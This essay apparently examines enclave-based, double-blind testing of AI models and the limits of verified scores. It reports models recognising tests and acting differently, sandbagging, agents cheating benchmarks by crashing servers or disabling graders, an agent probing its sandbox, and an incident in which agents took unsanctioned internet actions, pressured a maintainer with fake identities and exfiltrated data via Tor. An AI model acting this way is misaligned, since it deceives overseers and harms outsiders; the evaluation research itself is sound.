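Suppose each chip has an independent chance $f$ of failing. With $k$ chips, the chance that all of them fail is $f^k$, and the chance that at least one fails is $1-(1-f)^k$. If $f$ is 5%:

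| Number of chips | Chance that a cheat can fake every result | Chance that at least one machine leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |

The real benefit would be smaller because the chips don't fail independently. The 2025 attacks worked against both Intel and AMD. An Intel machine and an AMD machine might also use the same NVIDIA GPU and model server, so a flaw in any shared part could affect both runs.

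The institute could repeat only a random 100 of the 1,000 prompts on the second machine, so that a leak from that machine would expose only those 100. As with rechecking by a third party, a sample of that size would very probably catch a developer that had falsified 30 of the 1,000 answers, as long as the model gives repeatable answers.

This doesn't help the developer, which has to load all its weights onto both machines and so takes on most of the extra risk, while the institute gets most of the benefit. A second full run makes sense when the score matters a great deal and the weights are not especially valuable. For a company's best model, it would be better to put the effort into protecting one machine very carefully.

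### When the two sides are rival states

Suppose a Chinese institute wants to test an American model using private prompts about cyberattacks. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so the institute would have to consider whether the United States could make one of them certify a false key. No revocation list would reveal a forgery that the chip maker wanted to keep secret. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on chip makers from one country.

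Adding a test on a Chinese chip would make the score more convincing to both sides, because neither country could easily fake both results. But the American developer would have to load its weights onto a chip made by its rival, which might leak them. The Chinese institute would face the same risk with its prompts on the American chip. For rival states, the extra risk to secrecy could outweigh the benefit.

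*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al.) proposes a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together. Each side could bring secret tests or models, and only the agreed results would come out. Both sides would inspect all the hardware beforehand and monitor it continuously.

Nobody can check the full structure of a finished, state-of-the-art chip without destroying it, so Petrie and colleagues suggest taking samples apart and comparing them with the maker's design documents. If someone had altered 5% of the chips in a large batch, taking 60 apart would uncover at least one altered chip about 95% of the time, provided the inspectors could recognise the change. The two sides would then have to choose the chips for the test at random from the rest of the batch.

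Harack and colleagues also describe a method that relies less on the AI chip. Network devices would record cryptographic commitments for all data entering or leaving a state's AI machines. The state would later reveal selected data inside the neutral data centre, where a program would check that it matched the commitments and followed the agreed rules. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in an older factory. The researchers think such devices might take only several months of focused work, but say many questions remain about cost and difficulty at scale.

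States could use the network devices and enclaves in parallel, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different weaknesses. One advantage over copying the model onto a second maker's AI chip is that a commitment reveals nothing about the weights. The neutral data centre would still have to protect any data the states revealed there.

### The case for hardware that both sides can inspect

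Gloria Z argues that rivals will trust chips only when they can examine the designs, as they already do with widely used encryption methods and the Linux operating system. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and some open designs are used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Factories and supply chains are still hard to inspect, so an open design doesn't prove that a particular chip was built to it.

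Petrie and colleagues want to apply the same idea to AI hardware. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, open-source processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, check it against agreed rules and sign statements about it. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including its signing key.

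In a test between states, the developer's weights and the institute's prompts would stay inside the enclosure, and the guarantee processor, which can be inspected, would release only the score. This could work even if neither side fully trusted the AI chip, because a backdoor in the chip could not send data out unmonitored. But the chip might still give false answers or hide information in the score, so the guarantee processor would reduce the need to trust the chip without removing it.

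Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to use existing enclave features, a custom network device and simple physical protection such as locks and cameras. States could later share the design documents, take sample devices apart and supervise the factories. They could also program the devices to enforce rules as well as check claims, with changes requiring approval from several states. The researchers acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing could be abused, and see this approval requirement as one safeguard.

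Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find the idea excessive for today's problems, and others to think it would arrive too late for urgent ones. They argue that the research is worth funding in either case, because better hardware security has many other uses. They also accept that states with enough mutual trust might manage with simpler methods, such as inspections.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about adding new mechanisms to AI chips themselves. They see major technical and political problems, and expect it would take several years for new chips to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. They think states can't yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

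*AViD Workshop 2026* questions whether a state should rely mainly on reports from trusted chips in a data centre that its adversary controls. It describes outside measurements, such as those from sensors that record electricity use, as harder to manipulate in some ways. These sensors can distinguish broad types of work but would not show that a particular model had scored 4%, so they could support an attested test but not replace it.

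The first realistic use between rivals is probably a test of one model on one carefully guarded machine. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a few prototypes would be enough for internationally verifiable evaluations. Enforcing a limit on AI development would be much harder, because states would have to account for nearly every chip. Gloria Z estimates that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs could secretly use 1% of its computing to reach $10^{24}$ calculations, the strict training limit in one proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

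## What a verified score does not show

If the chip was genuine, the software had no flaws, and the public gets the model that the institute tested, then the signed 4% accurately measures how often that model helped with 1,000 particular prompts. But the institute wants to know how much help a determined person could get from the model, and the answer could still be far above 4%.

### Weak elicitation

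Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, and a fixed set of prompts, each sent once, does little of this. Someone determined to grow a pathogen would rephrase a refused request, split it into innocent-looking questions, give the model search tools and let it reason for longer. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling can't efficiently cover all the inputs a model might receive, so black-box results depend on which techniques the evaluator uses.

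A score also depends on how much computing power the AI agent may use on a task, which evaluators usually cap. In 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising those caps changed how capable agents appeared and how hard a task they could solve. A sealed test with a low cap would underestimate the model's abilities and still produce a valid signature.

AISI has also published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards of even the best-defended systems. If none of the 1,000 biology prompts uses a jailbreak like this, the 4% applies only to people who haven't found one.

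The institute could make the test less rigid by including an attacker program in its task set. Inside the enclave, the program would read each refusal, rewrite the request and try again, perhaps 50 times. The score would be the share of dangerous tasks on which any attempt succeeded. But the developer would have to approve a longer and less predictable program.

Elicitation also takes time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build tools for the model or rerun tests that failed. AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a double-blind test, the two sides might spend part of such a short period approving code.

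A developer can supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which never had the training that teaches refusals. If that version helped on 600 of the 1,000 prompts, the institute would know that the public model had the knowledge and scored 4% because it refused. But the helpful-only version has different weights, and so a different hash. The institute would have to take the developer's word that the two versions were otherwise the same, or check an attested record of the training. Fine-tuning the public model inside the enclave, on the institute's own examples, would avoid this problem and give a more reliable upper limit.

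### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, lists four recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their written reasoning about being tested.

Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and found that it took covert actions less often when the reasoning mentioned being tested. When they removed passages about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

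Reading a model's reasoning reveals only the suspicions of being tested that it writes down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unwritten test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. Using a later method that turns internal activity into readable text, it found signs of recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned a test. Apollo Research argues for deeper access and would benefit from it, but these measurements come from Anthropic and from a joint project with OpenAI, so they are hard to dismiss as lobbying.

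These figures don't show how much recognition would change a biology score. Suppose the model recognizes 600 of the 1,000 prompts as a test and helps on 1% of them, but helps on 8.5% of the other 400. It then gives 6 + 34 = 40 helpful answers, for a score of 4%. If the two groups are otherwise alike and real requests never look like a test, the rate in real use would be 8.5%. The score could also be too high, since a model might answer more freely when a prompt looks like a test whose answers nobody will use.

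An agent with tools can learn about its situation from more than the wording of a prompt. In an experiment published in April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out how and why it was there. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent concluded that it was in a test. It also found the organisation's name in network settings and security certificates, and inferred an employee's full name from a username. One request to an internal service returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a timeline of AISI's research. AISI tried to block these routes after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to get the same information.

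AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the experiment shows what an agent can learn, but not how often one would investigate unprompted. Still, it suggests that hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. Removing every identifying detail may not work, because an empty environment is also a clue, as AISI notes. An enclave with no internet connection and no other users would look very different from an ordinary workplace. In a question-and-answer test, the model can't inspect the machine, but a blunt request for dangerous biology may still reveal the test.

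The worst case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The correct weights would then produce a misleading score, and every hash would still match.

### Tasks that need tools, networks and long runs

Some dangerous abilities appear only when a model works as an agent, using tools, looking at the results and deciding what to do next. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a cyber range (a simulated company network for practising attacks), which is very different from a list of questions. AISI spent five months building it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

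*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows networks, for corporate use, management and research. Their protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The model starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login details for the Windows networks. It has to recover the hash of the main administrator's password for the research network, and AISI did not plant a route for it to find.

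GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what public users can do.

| | Sealed biology test | One Zero Energy run with GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer 1,000 separate prompts | Take control of one network |
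| Tokens | About 500,000 | 73.1 million (median) |
| Time | Minutes | 15.4 hours (median) |
| What the model can use | Nothing | A Linux machine, hacking tools and the network |
| Model cost | Not fixed | $168 (median) |

A list of questions about hacking could not have produced this result. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

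Trask and colleagues' sealed test used only a list of prompts. To run Zero Energy double-blind, the two sides could put the whole range inside the enclave with the model, but that would be awkward because the range consists of many virtual machines. AISI already had to turn off one Windows security feature that worked badly when one virtual machine ran inside another.

The range could also stay on AISI's computers and exchange commands and results with the model in the enclave. This seems more practical, because agents already use models over ordinary interfaces in much the same way. But the connection would have to stay open for many hours, and each command would be another output that could carry secrets. The enclave would also not contain the agent, since it is designed to keep the computer's operator out. That is a serious concern, because AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine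 cyber evaluation had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Attestation would not have caught the main flaw in the Zero Energy test. A mistake in the router's settings let the models send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. If the router had been part of an enclave, the hardware would have measured the faulty settings accurately, and the measurement would have matched what AISI expected because AISI had written those settings.

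The simulated company in the range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, cloud services or real users. These gaps probably made the attack easier than it would be against a well-defended company. However, AISI says that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

Agents can also get the right result by cheating. In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described a search of the centre's old test logs for cheating. On an internal benchmark about exploiting known software flaws, a model succeeded by crashing the server instead of using the flaw in at least 4.8% of the logs. On two public benchmarks, models looked up solutions online, installed newer versions of the code they were supposed to fix, or disabled the checks that graded them, with each kind of cheating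 found in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its tests of cyber ability.

In each case the scoring code followed its rules, so a signature on the score would have been valid. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts, with help from AI tools, to catch such cases. If only the score leaves the enclave, the institute can't read the transcripts, so it would have to run the transcript checker inside the enclave or negotiate the release of full logs.

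### The argument over black-box access

All these problems are harder to solve with only black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors also need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal calculations. This lets them mount stronger attacks, look for dangerous knowledge that the model refuses to reveal, and fine-tune the model to bring that knowledge out. The paper also argues that auditors should have information about how the developer trained and deployed the model.

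Newer evidence supports the case for access beyond prompts. Charnock and colleagues, including Casper, cite 2025 studies in which attacks on a model's internal signals could expose abilities that prompts had missed entirely. The work on Claude Mythos Preview also found that most of the model's recognition that it was being tested was not visible in its outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny.

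People who audit algorithms commercially have been less convinced. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, a working black-box auditor, criticised the paper as academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. It argues that black-box tests work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks, and reflect how the system would behave in practice.

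The argument depends on the last claim. That claim is reasonable for a simple algorithm, which behaves the same in an audit as in ordinary use unless the company intervenes. It is much weaker for a model like o3, whose behavior varied with its reasoning about being tested. Black-box tests can still show that a model is dangerous, because working instructions for a weapon are evidence however the tester obtained them. Deeper access matters most when the institute wants to infer low risk from a low score.

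*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says that developers refuse deeper access mainly because they worry it would make the model easier to steal, and that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Charnock and colleagues cite research that supports this concern, suggesting that an evaluator with access to internal signals could reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including its weights.

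Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Either arrangement protects the developer but not the institute, whose prompts and methods would again be on the developer's machines.

### A controlled exit for internal signals

An enclave could protect both sides while giving the institute more than answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, examined how outsiders could safely look at a model's internals. Tlaie has since worked on a design at Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil worked with him, say the design gives the evaluator four tools:

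- Activation capture copies the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes a prompt. These numbers, called activations, are the model's working state.
- Representation steering changes the activations to strengthen or weaken a concept.
- Expert-routing analysis records which parts of the model handle each token, in models that use only some of their weights at a time.
- Input gradients show how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, which helps an evaluator find effective attacks.

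*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar architecture. The model runs in an enclave, and a standard interface provides selected signals but never the raw weights. A controlled exit limits how much information can leave. The system can be deployed in three ways, which divide trust differently between the parties.

The institute could use such a system to check whether the model had recognised the biology prompts as a test:

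1. The institute supplies pairs of prompts. One in each pair reads like a test and the other like an ordinary request.
2. The enclave records the activations, $h$, at one layer and calculates the average difference between the two kinds of prompt:
$$v = \overline{h}_{\text{test}} - \overline{h}_{\text{ordinary}}$$
3. For each biology prompt, the enclave calculates $s = v \cdot h$. A high value means that the model's internal state resembles its state when it reads a test.
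4. The enclave runs the prompts again with that pattern weakened, replacing $h$ with $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. It then compares the two scores.

If the score rose from 4% to 8%, the institute would have evidence that the model's recognition that it was being tested had lowered the score. Anthropic tried this kind of steering on its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain forms of misaligned behaviour. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to use it whenever a developer does so internally.

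The pattern $v$ might capture some unintended difference between the two sets of prompts, such as formal wording. Steering can also disrupt a model in unrelated ways, so the institute should repeat step 4 with random patterns of the same size and check that the score stays near 4%. It should also keep its prompt pairs secret, because a developer who had them could train the model to produce an innocent-looking score on that particular measure.

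The controlled exit matters because raw activations contain so much data. A model with 80 layers and 8,000 numbers per layer, stored at two bytes each, produces 1.28 megabytes of activations per token. The 500,000 tokens in the biology answers would therefore produce 640 gigabytes, more than enough for a serious attempt at reverse engineering. The 1,000 values of $s$ fit in 2 kilobytes. If the enclave did the analysis inside and released only the results, the institute could get most of what it needs at a small fraction of the risk.

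### The GLM-5.1 test

In 2026, Pour Demain tried part of this design on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, running on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs in a Tinfoil enclave. Pour Demain read the activations with vllm-lens, AISI's open-source tool for vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

McCann-Sayles and Verma report that enclave protection added 33% to 38% to the running time when the tool was attached. Their more detailed figures give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, while the 38.3% comes from a set of timings that they don't link to a named model. Those timings are useful because they separate the possible causes:

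| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vLLM | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| vLLM with bundling off, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| vLLM with bundling off and vllm-lens attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

vLLM normally uses a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the main processor's whole sequence of instructions to the GPU once, then replays the recording with a single command for each new token. This is the bundling that nearly eliminated the delay in Asad and Grunseid's measurements.

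vllm-lens can't work with these recordings. It attaches small pieces of Python code to the model's layers, and each piece copies out the activations when its layer runs. A replay happens entirely on the GPU and never runs the Python code. The tool therefore turns the recordings off, and the main processor goes back to sending every instruction separately.

Without recordings, the two chips use the encrypted link between them far more often, and an enclave's delays arise in that link. The middle row of the table shows that turning off the recordings causes most of the added time, even without the tool. Copying the activations adds only a few percentage points. With recordings on, protection slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%.

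These percentages understate how much looking inside the model slows a run, because both of the runs they compare are already slow. Turning the recordings off made the unprotected run take about 3.6 times as long. With both the tool and the enclave, a run took about 4.9 times as long as with normal unprotected vLLM. At that rate, a biology test that normally takes a little over three minutes would take about 16, which is still no obstacle for an institute. A 15-hour agent test could take about three days if the model's own computing accounts for most of the time.

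A better tool could recover much of the lost speed. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning recordings off only for the layers the evaluator wants to examine. If the institute needs one layer out of 80, the other 79 could run normally.

Speed is probably an easier problem than preventing theft of the model. Because GLM-5.1's weights are public, the test couldn't show whether the access controls would stop an evaluator who was trying to extract a secret model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* says that the underlying enclave technology is ready for production, but that developers still have to build and validate the layer that selects and releases the signals. It recommends a small pilot facility. The most useful pilot would include a team that tries to steal the weights through the permitted signals, since a developer has little reason to trust that layer until someone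 has seriously tried to get past it.

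## Who hosts, approves, checks and publishes

In what Tinfoil (2026) calls a clean room, the auditor supplies the test and the developer the weights. Someone also has to host the machine, read the code, check the attestation report, grade the answers, keep the records and settle disputes. Each job gives its holder some power over the score, and an organisation that holds several may be able to get around the hardware's protection.

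### Eight jobs

| Job | Power it gives | Keep it apart from | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the model | Choosing a more cautious version | Hosting, checking and grading | The developer |
| Writing the tasks | Making the test too easy or too hard | Supplying the model and, ideally, grading | The institute, or a consortium such as MLCommons |
| Hosting and paying | Stopping or delaying the test, and physical access to the machine | Supplying the model and checking | A computing centre with no stake in the score |
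| Reviewing code | Blocking the test | Writing the same code | Both sides, plus an inspector for hidden code |
| Checking attestation | Approving a fake or outdated machine | Hosting and supplying the model | Each side, or an accredited laboratory |
| Judging answers | Raising or lowering the score | Supplying the model | The institute's experts, with a second team |
| Keeping the log | Refusing or delaying entries | Hosting and grading | Two unrelated organisations |
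| Settling disputes | Ordering a new run or opening secret evidence | Every other job | A panel that both sides choose beforehand |

No participant needs to delegate all of the attestation checking. In Trask and colleagues' design, each participant verifies the report, so "no party has to trust another participant's verdict". An auditor can do the harder job of rebuilding the software. This would help small evaluators, which often have limited resources, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

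An accredited laboratory could check attestation for many institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK Accreditation Service certify companies that evaluate AI, using requirements that AISI would help set. Checking attestation would suit such a scheme because two competent laboratories should always reach the same answer, though they would still need a common procedure. NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

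Grading involves more judgment. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only AVERI saw the answers in its test of Gemini. A mistake by its graders would therefore have been hard for anyone else to catch. In the biology test, a second team could regrade the 40 answers marked as useful and 200 of the others, chosen at random, without seeing the first team's marks.

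A developer could pay for the machine without controlling it, for example by paying a fixed fee in advance while the institute chooses the host. If the developer also held the cloud account, it could shut the machine down.

### Stopping, refusing and seeing the score first

A developer that hosts the enclave and sees the score could discard a bad result and try again. Repeating the test on the same model wouldn't help much. If the true rate is 4%, the best of five runs would average no lower than about 3.3%. Switching to a more cautious model between runs could lower the score much further.

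The transparency log would expose discarded runs, but the two sides should also agree beforehand on how many runs to allow and which one counts.

Either side can also prevent a test by withholding approval of the code. Sometimes this is the right decision, for example if the scoring code could leak the weights. But a developer could use objections to delay a test until after a product launch, and an institute could hold out for access it doesn't need. A deadline, with written reasons for any refusal, would let the dispute panel tell these cases apart.

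The power that comes from being the only party to receive the results is easier to overlook. It lets a developer hide a bad score. An institute with that power can do the same, and may want to, because it could need the developer's goodwill to test the next model. AISI, for example, has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. There is no sign that these have influenced its published results, but readers shouldn't have to trust that they haven't.

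The enclave could send the signed score to both sides at once and publish a hash of it in the log. The institute would reveal the score after a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, giving the developer time to fix a dangerous flaw. As with individual answers, the enclave would have to add a secret random value before hashing, because otherwise anyone could find the score by hashing all 1,001 possible scores.

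### Two ways to run the biology test

Suppose the developer hosts the enclave in its own cloud and also runs the service that checks the attestation report. The institute writes the prompts and grades the answers. The service reports that everything matches, but the prompts go to an ordinary server running a more cautious model. That model helps on ten of the 1,000 prompts, so the institute announces a score of 1%. Only the developer had to lie, and it now has all the prompts.

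In the other arrangement, an independent computing centre hosts the enclave. The institute and an accredited laboratory each check the chip's signed report and compare the hash of the weights with one the developer published earlier. The laboratory also reads the hidden inference code under a confidentiality agreement. Two other organisations keep copies of the log. The same trick would fail here unless the developer could also forge the chip's report.

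| Question | Developer hosts and checks | Neutral host and independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Which model answered? | Open, because the institute has only the developer's word | Answered for one particular weights file, if the chip is sound |
| Did the tasks run as written? | Open, because the developer could fake the check or discard runs | Mostly answered, if the laboratory understood the hidden code |
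| Who saw what? | Open for the prompts, while the weights stay with the developer | Mostly answered for the machine, but the institute or laboratory could still leak secrets |
| Does the public get the same model? | Open | Open until the public service proves what it runs |
| Does the score measure the property? | Open | Open, because it depends on the institute's prompts and grading |

An institute that can change only one thing should do its own check of the chip's report, which takes seconds and doesn't require another organisation. Moving the machine to a neutral host also makes a physical attack harder, but the developer has to send its weights to someone else's building and might well refuse to do that with its best model.

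A completely neutral host may be hard to find, since several large cloud companies also develop AI. Nonprofits can also have ties to developers. OpenMined, for example, lists Google, Microsoft and Meta/PyTorch among PySyft's early funders, although it also has multi-year support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Any organisation that hosts or checks a test should publish its funding and its commercial links to the developer.

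### Dividing the security work

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) has proposed a way to divide security duties between developers and evaluators. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, partly through three workshops, for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their access–risk matrix compares the types of access an evaluator might have with the harm each could lead to. A "High" rating means an attack would be much harder without that access.

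| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | Medium |
| The model's internals, read-only | High | High | Not rated |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | High | Not rated |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings support giving the institute answers and selected signals instead of the weights. They also show why hosting is sensitive. Hurel and colleagues describe access to infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke, and also give it a high rating for stolen credentials. They call all the ratings indicative because there is little public evidence about real incidents.

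The matrix covers only the risks that evaluators' access creates for developers and their models. It omits the risk that a developer reads an institute's secret prompts, which a double-blind test is also meant to prevent.

The same focus affects how the report divides the work between developers and evaluators. It lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each of seven risks, 21 sets in all. Developers are solely responsible for eight sets, including all seven technical ones, and share the other 13 with evaluators.

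This makes sense when an evaluator uses the developer's own servers, but in a sealed test it would put the developer in charge of the enclave meant to keep the institute's prompts secret. The host should run the enclave instead, and each side should manage its own keys. The shared duties need less change. They include security training, reporting breaches, closing accounts when a test ends, and telling the developer about newly discovered dangerous abilities within an agreed number of hours. The institute would need to meet that deadline even if the public score came later.

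Google supported the project financially, though the authors say their views are not necessarily Google's. The focus on protecting developers' property fits Google's interests, although making developers responsible for so much of the work doesn't obviously favour it. The study excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement. A government institute should therefore treat the framework as a starting point and work out separately which duties come with its public role.

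### When the institute causes the problem

The institute may be tempted to publish selectively or grade badly, but it can also harm outsiders through carelessness, as AISI found in July 2026 while testing AI agents' hacking abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated computer networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

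Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, although most of the actions came from one sustained effort.

The gravest incident involved an open-source project, into which one agent tried to slip harmful code. It used several invented online identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

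AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools; they did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had also arranged for the developers' cyber safeguards to be off. In some runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe there was no solution within the rules. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for older models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

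An enclave wouldn't have prevented any of this, just as it wouldn't have caught the faulty router settings in Zero Energy. RUSI's matrix wouldn't have helped much either. Hurel and colleagues mention models that misbehave on their own, but their study focuses on what people do.

Separating jobs within AISI did help. Its security team, not the team running the evaluation, noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, on July 25, and the security team was using general monitoring that wasn't designed to watch evaluations.

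The incident also meant that some runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Counting each of those runs as a separate trial would overstate the evidence.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor each run as it happens, and review how it designs evaluations. On October 1, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its evaluations. It described this work as a first phase.

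These are sensible reforms, and AISI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing account. But AISI itself ran the test, investigated the failure and reported on the repairs. It said in the incident report that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit AI evaluator, do an independent review, and that the two were still agreeing on the scope. Developers and other institutes should give more weight to that review than to AISI's assurances.

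Other evaluators have had similar problems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* links many recent incidents at several organisations to internet access during tests, and calls for urgent discussion of common standards. Accreditation should therefore cover how an evaluator contains a model, as well as whether the evaluator can write good questions.

These incidents also mean that someone must be able to stop a dangerous agent immediately, even though whoever has that power could use it to hide a bad score. The best compromise is probably to let the host, the developer and the institute each stop a run without asking permission. The log would record who stopped the run and when, and the dispute panel would decide whether to repeat it. A monitoring program inside the enclave could watch the agent's actions without showing the private prompts to the host.

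### Looking after the secret prompts

An enclave protects the prompts during a test, but the institute has to protect them for years before and after it. A small team, separate from the staff who negotiate with developers, should be responsible for this. Two people should have to approve each decryption, and the team should record who opened which prompts.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector, so some of its prompt writers may later work for developers and take their memory of the prompts with them. If ten people each write 100 prompts and can't see the others' work, one departure puts only a tenth of the test at risk.

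The team also needs a successor, because institutes can close or change direction. According to Hurel and colleagues, the mandate of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation shifted toward national security in 2025. A partner institute could hold an encrypted backup of the prompts, with the key divided so that the institute couldn't read them alone.

The institute could write 2,000 prompts in one batch and divide them at random into ten groups of 200. The first annual test would use five groups. Each year after that, the institute would retire the oldest group and add an unused one, so 800 of the 1,000 prompts would carry over. This overlap would make scores easier to compare over time than if all the prompts were replaced at once. The full set would last for six annual tests.

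The institute can also use this rotation to detect leaks. Because the groups are random, a model should help equally often on old and new prompts. Suppose it gives useful answers to eight of the 200 new prompts (4%) and eight of the 800 old ones (1%). If the prompts are independent, the chance of at least eight of the 16 useful answers falling in the new group by luck is about 0.7%. The institute should then suspect that the developer has seen the old prompts, and rely on the new ones.

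All the wordings of one idea have to stay in the same group, or retiring a group would leave close copies of its prompts in use. Grouping them this way makes the leak check less sensitive, because the prompts within a group are no longer independent.

The institute should retire a prompt early if it sent the prompt through a developer's ordinary interface without a reliable guarantee of deletion, or if someone later stole the signing key of a machine that held the prompt. It should also ask experts each year whether answering the prompts would still be dangerous, because a useful answer about a laboratory method reveals less about the model once the method is in textbooks. A low score alone is not a reason to retire a prompt, since a safe model should refuse to answer it.

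Once prompts are retired, the institute could publish the harmless ones so that outsiders can judge its work. Vetted biologists could review the dangerous ones in private and publish their opinion of the test.

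## What gives an institute access to the model

A sealed test needs the developer's help. As of late 2026, the institutes in Britain, the United States and Singapore test closed models that companies choose to share. Only the European Union has the legal power to demand access.

| | Why a developer takes part | What a refusal costs it |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary cooperation | Bad publicity |
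| United States | Voluntary agreements, with export controls in the background | No formal penalty, but the government can restrict foreign sales |
| European Union | The AI Act | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Singapore | Partnerships | No known penalty |

### What Britain gets by asking

The AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its access to unreleased models depends on companies' goodwill, but has sometimes been extensive. AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

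According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data from its misuse classifiers. The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its defences.

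A sealed test of 1,000 biology prompts would provide much less. AISI would learn how often the finished model helped, but not why a filter had missed a request or how to fix it.

### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable US organisations did get access. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as saying this was the first time a company had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

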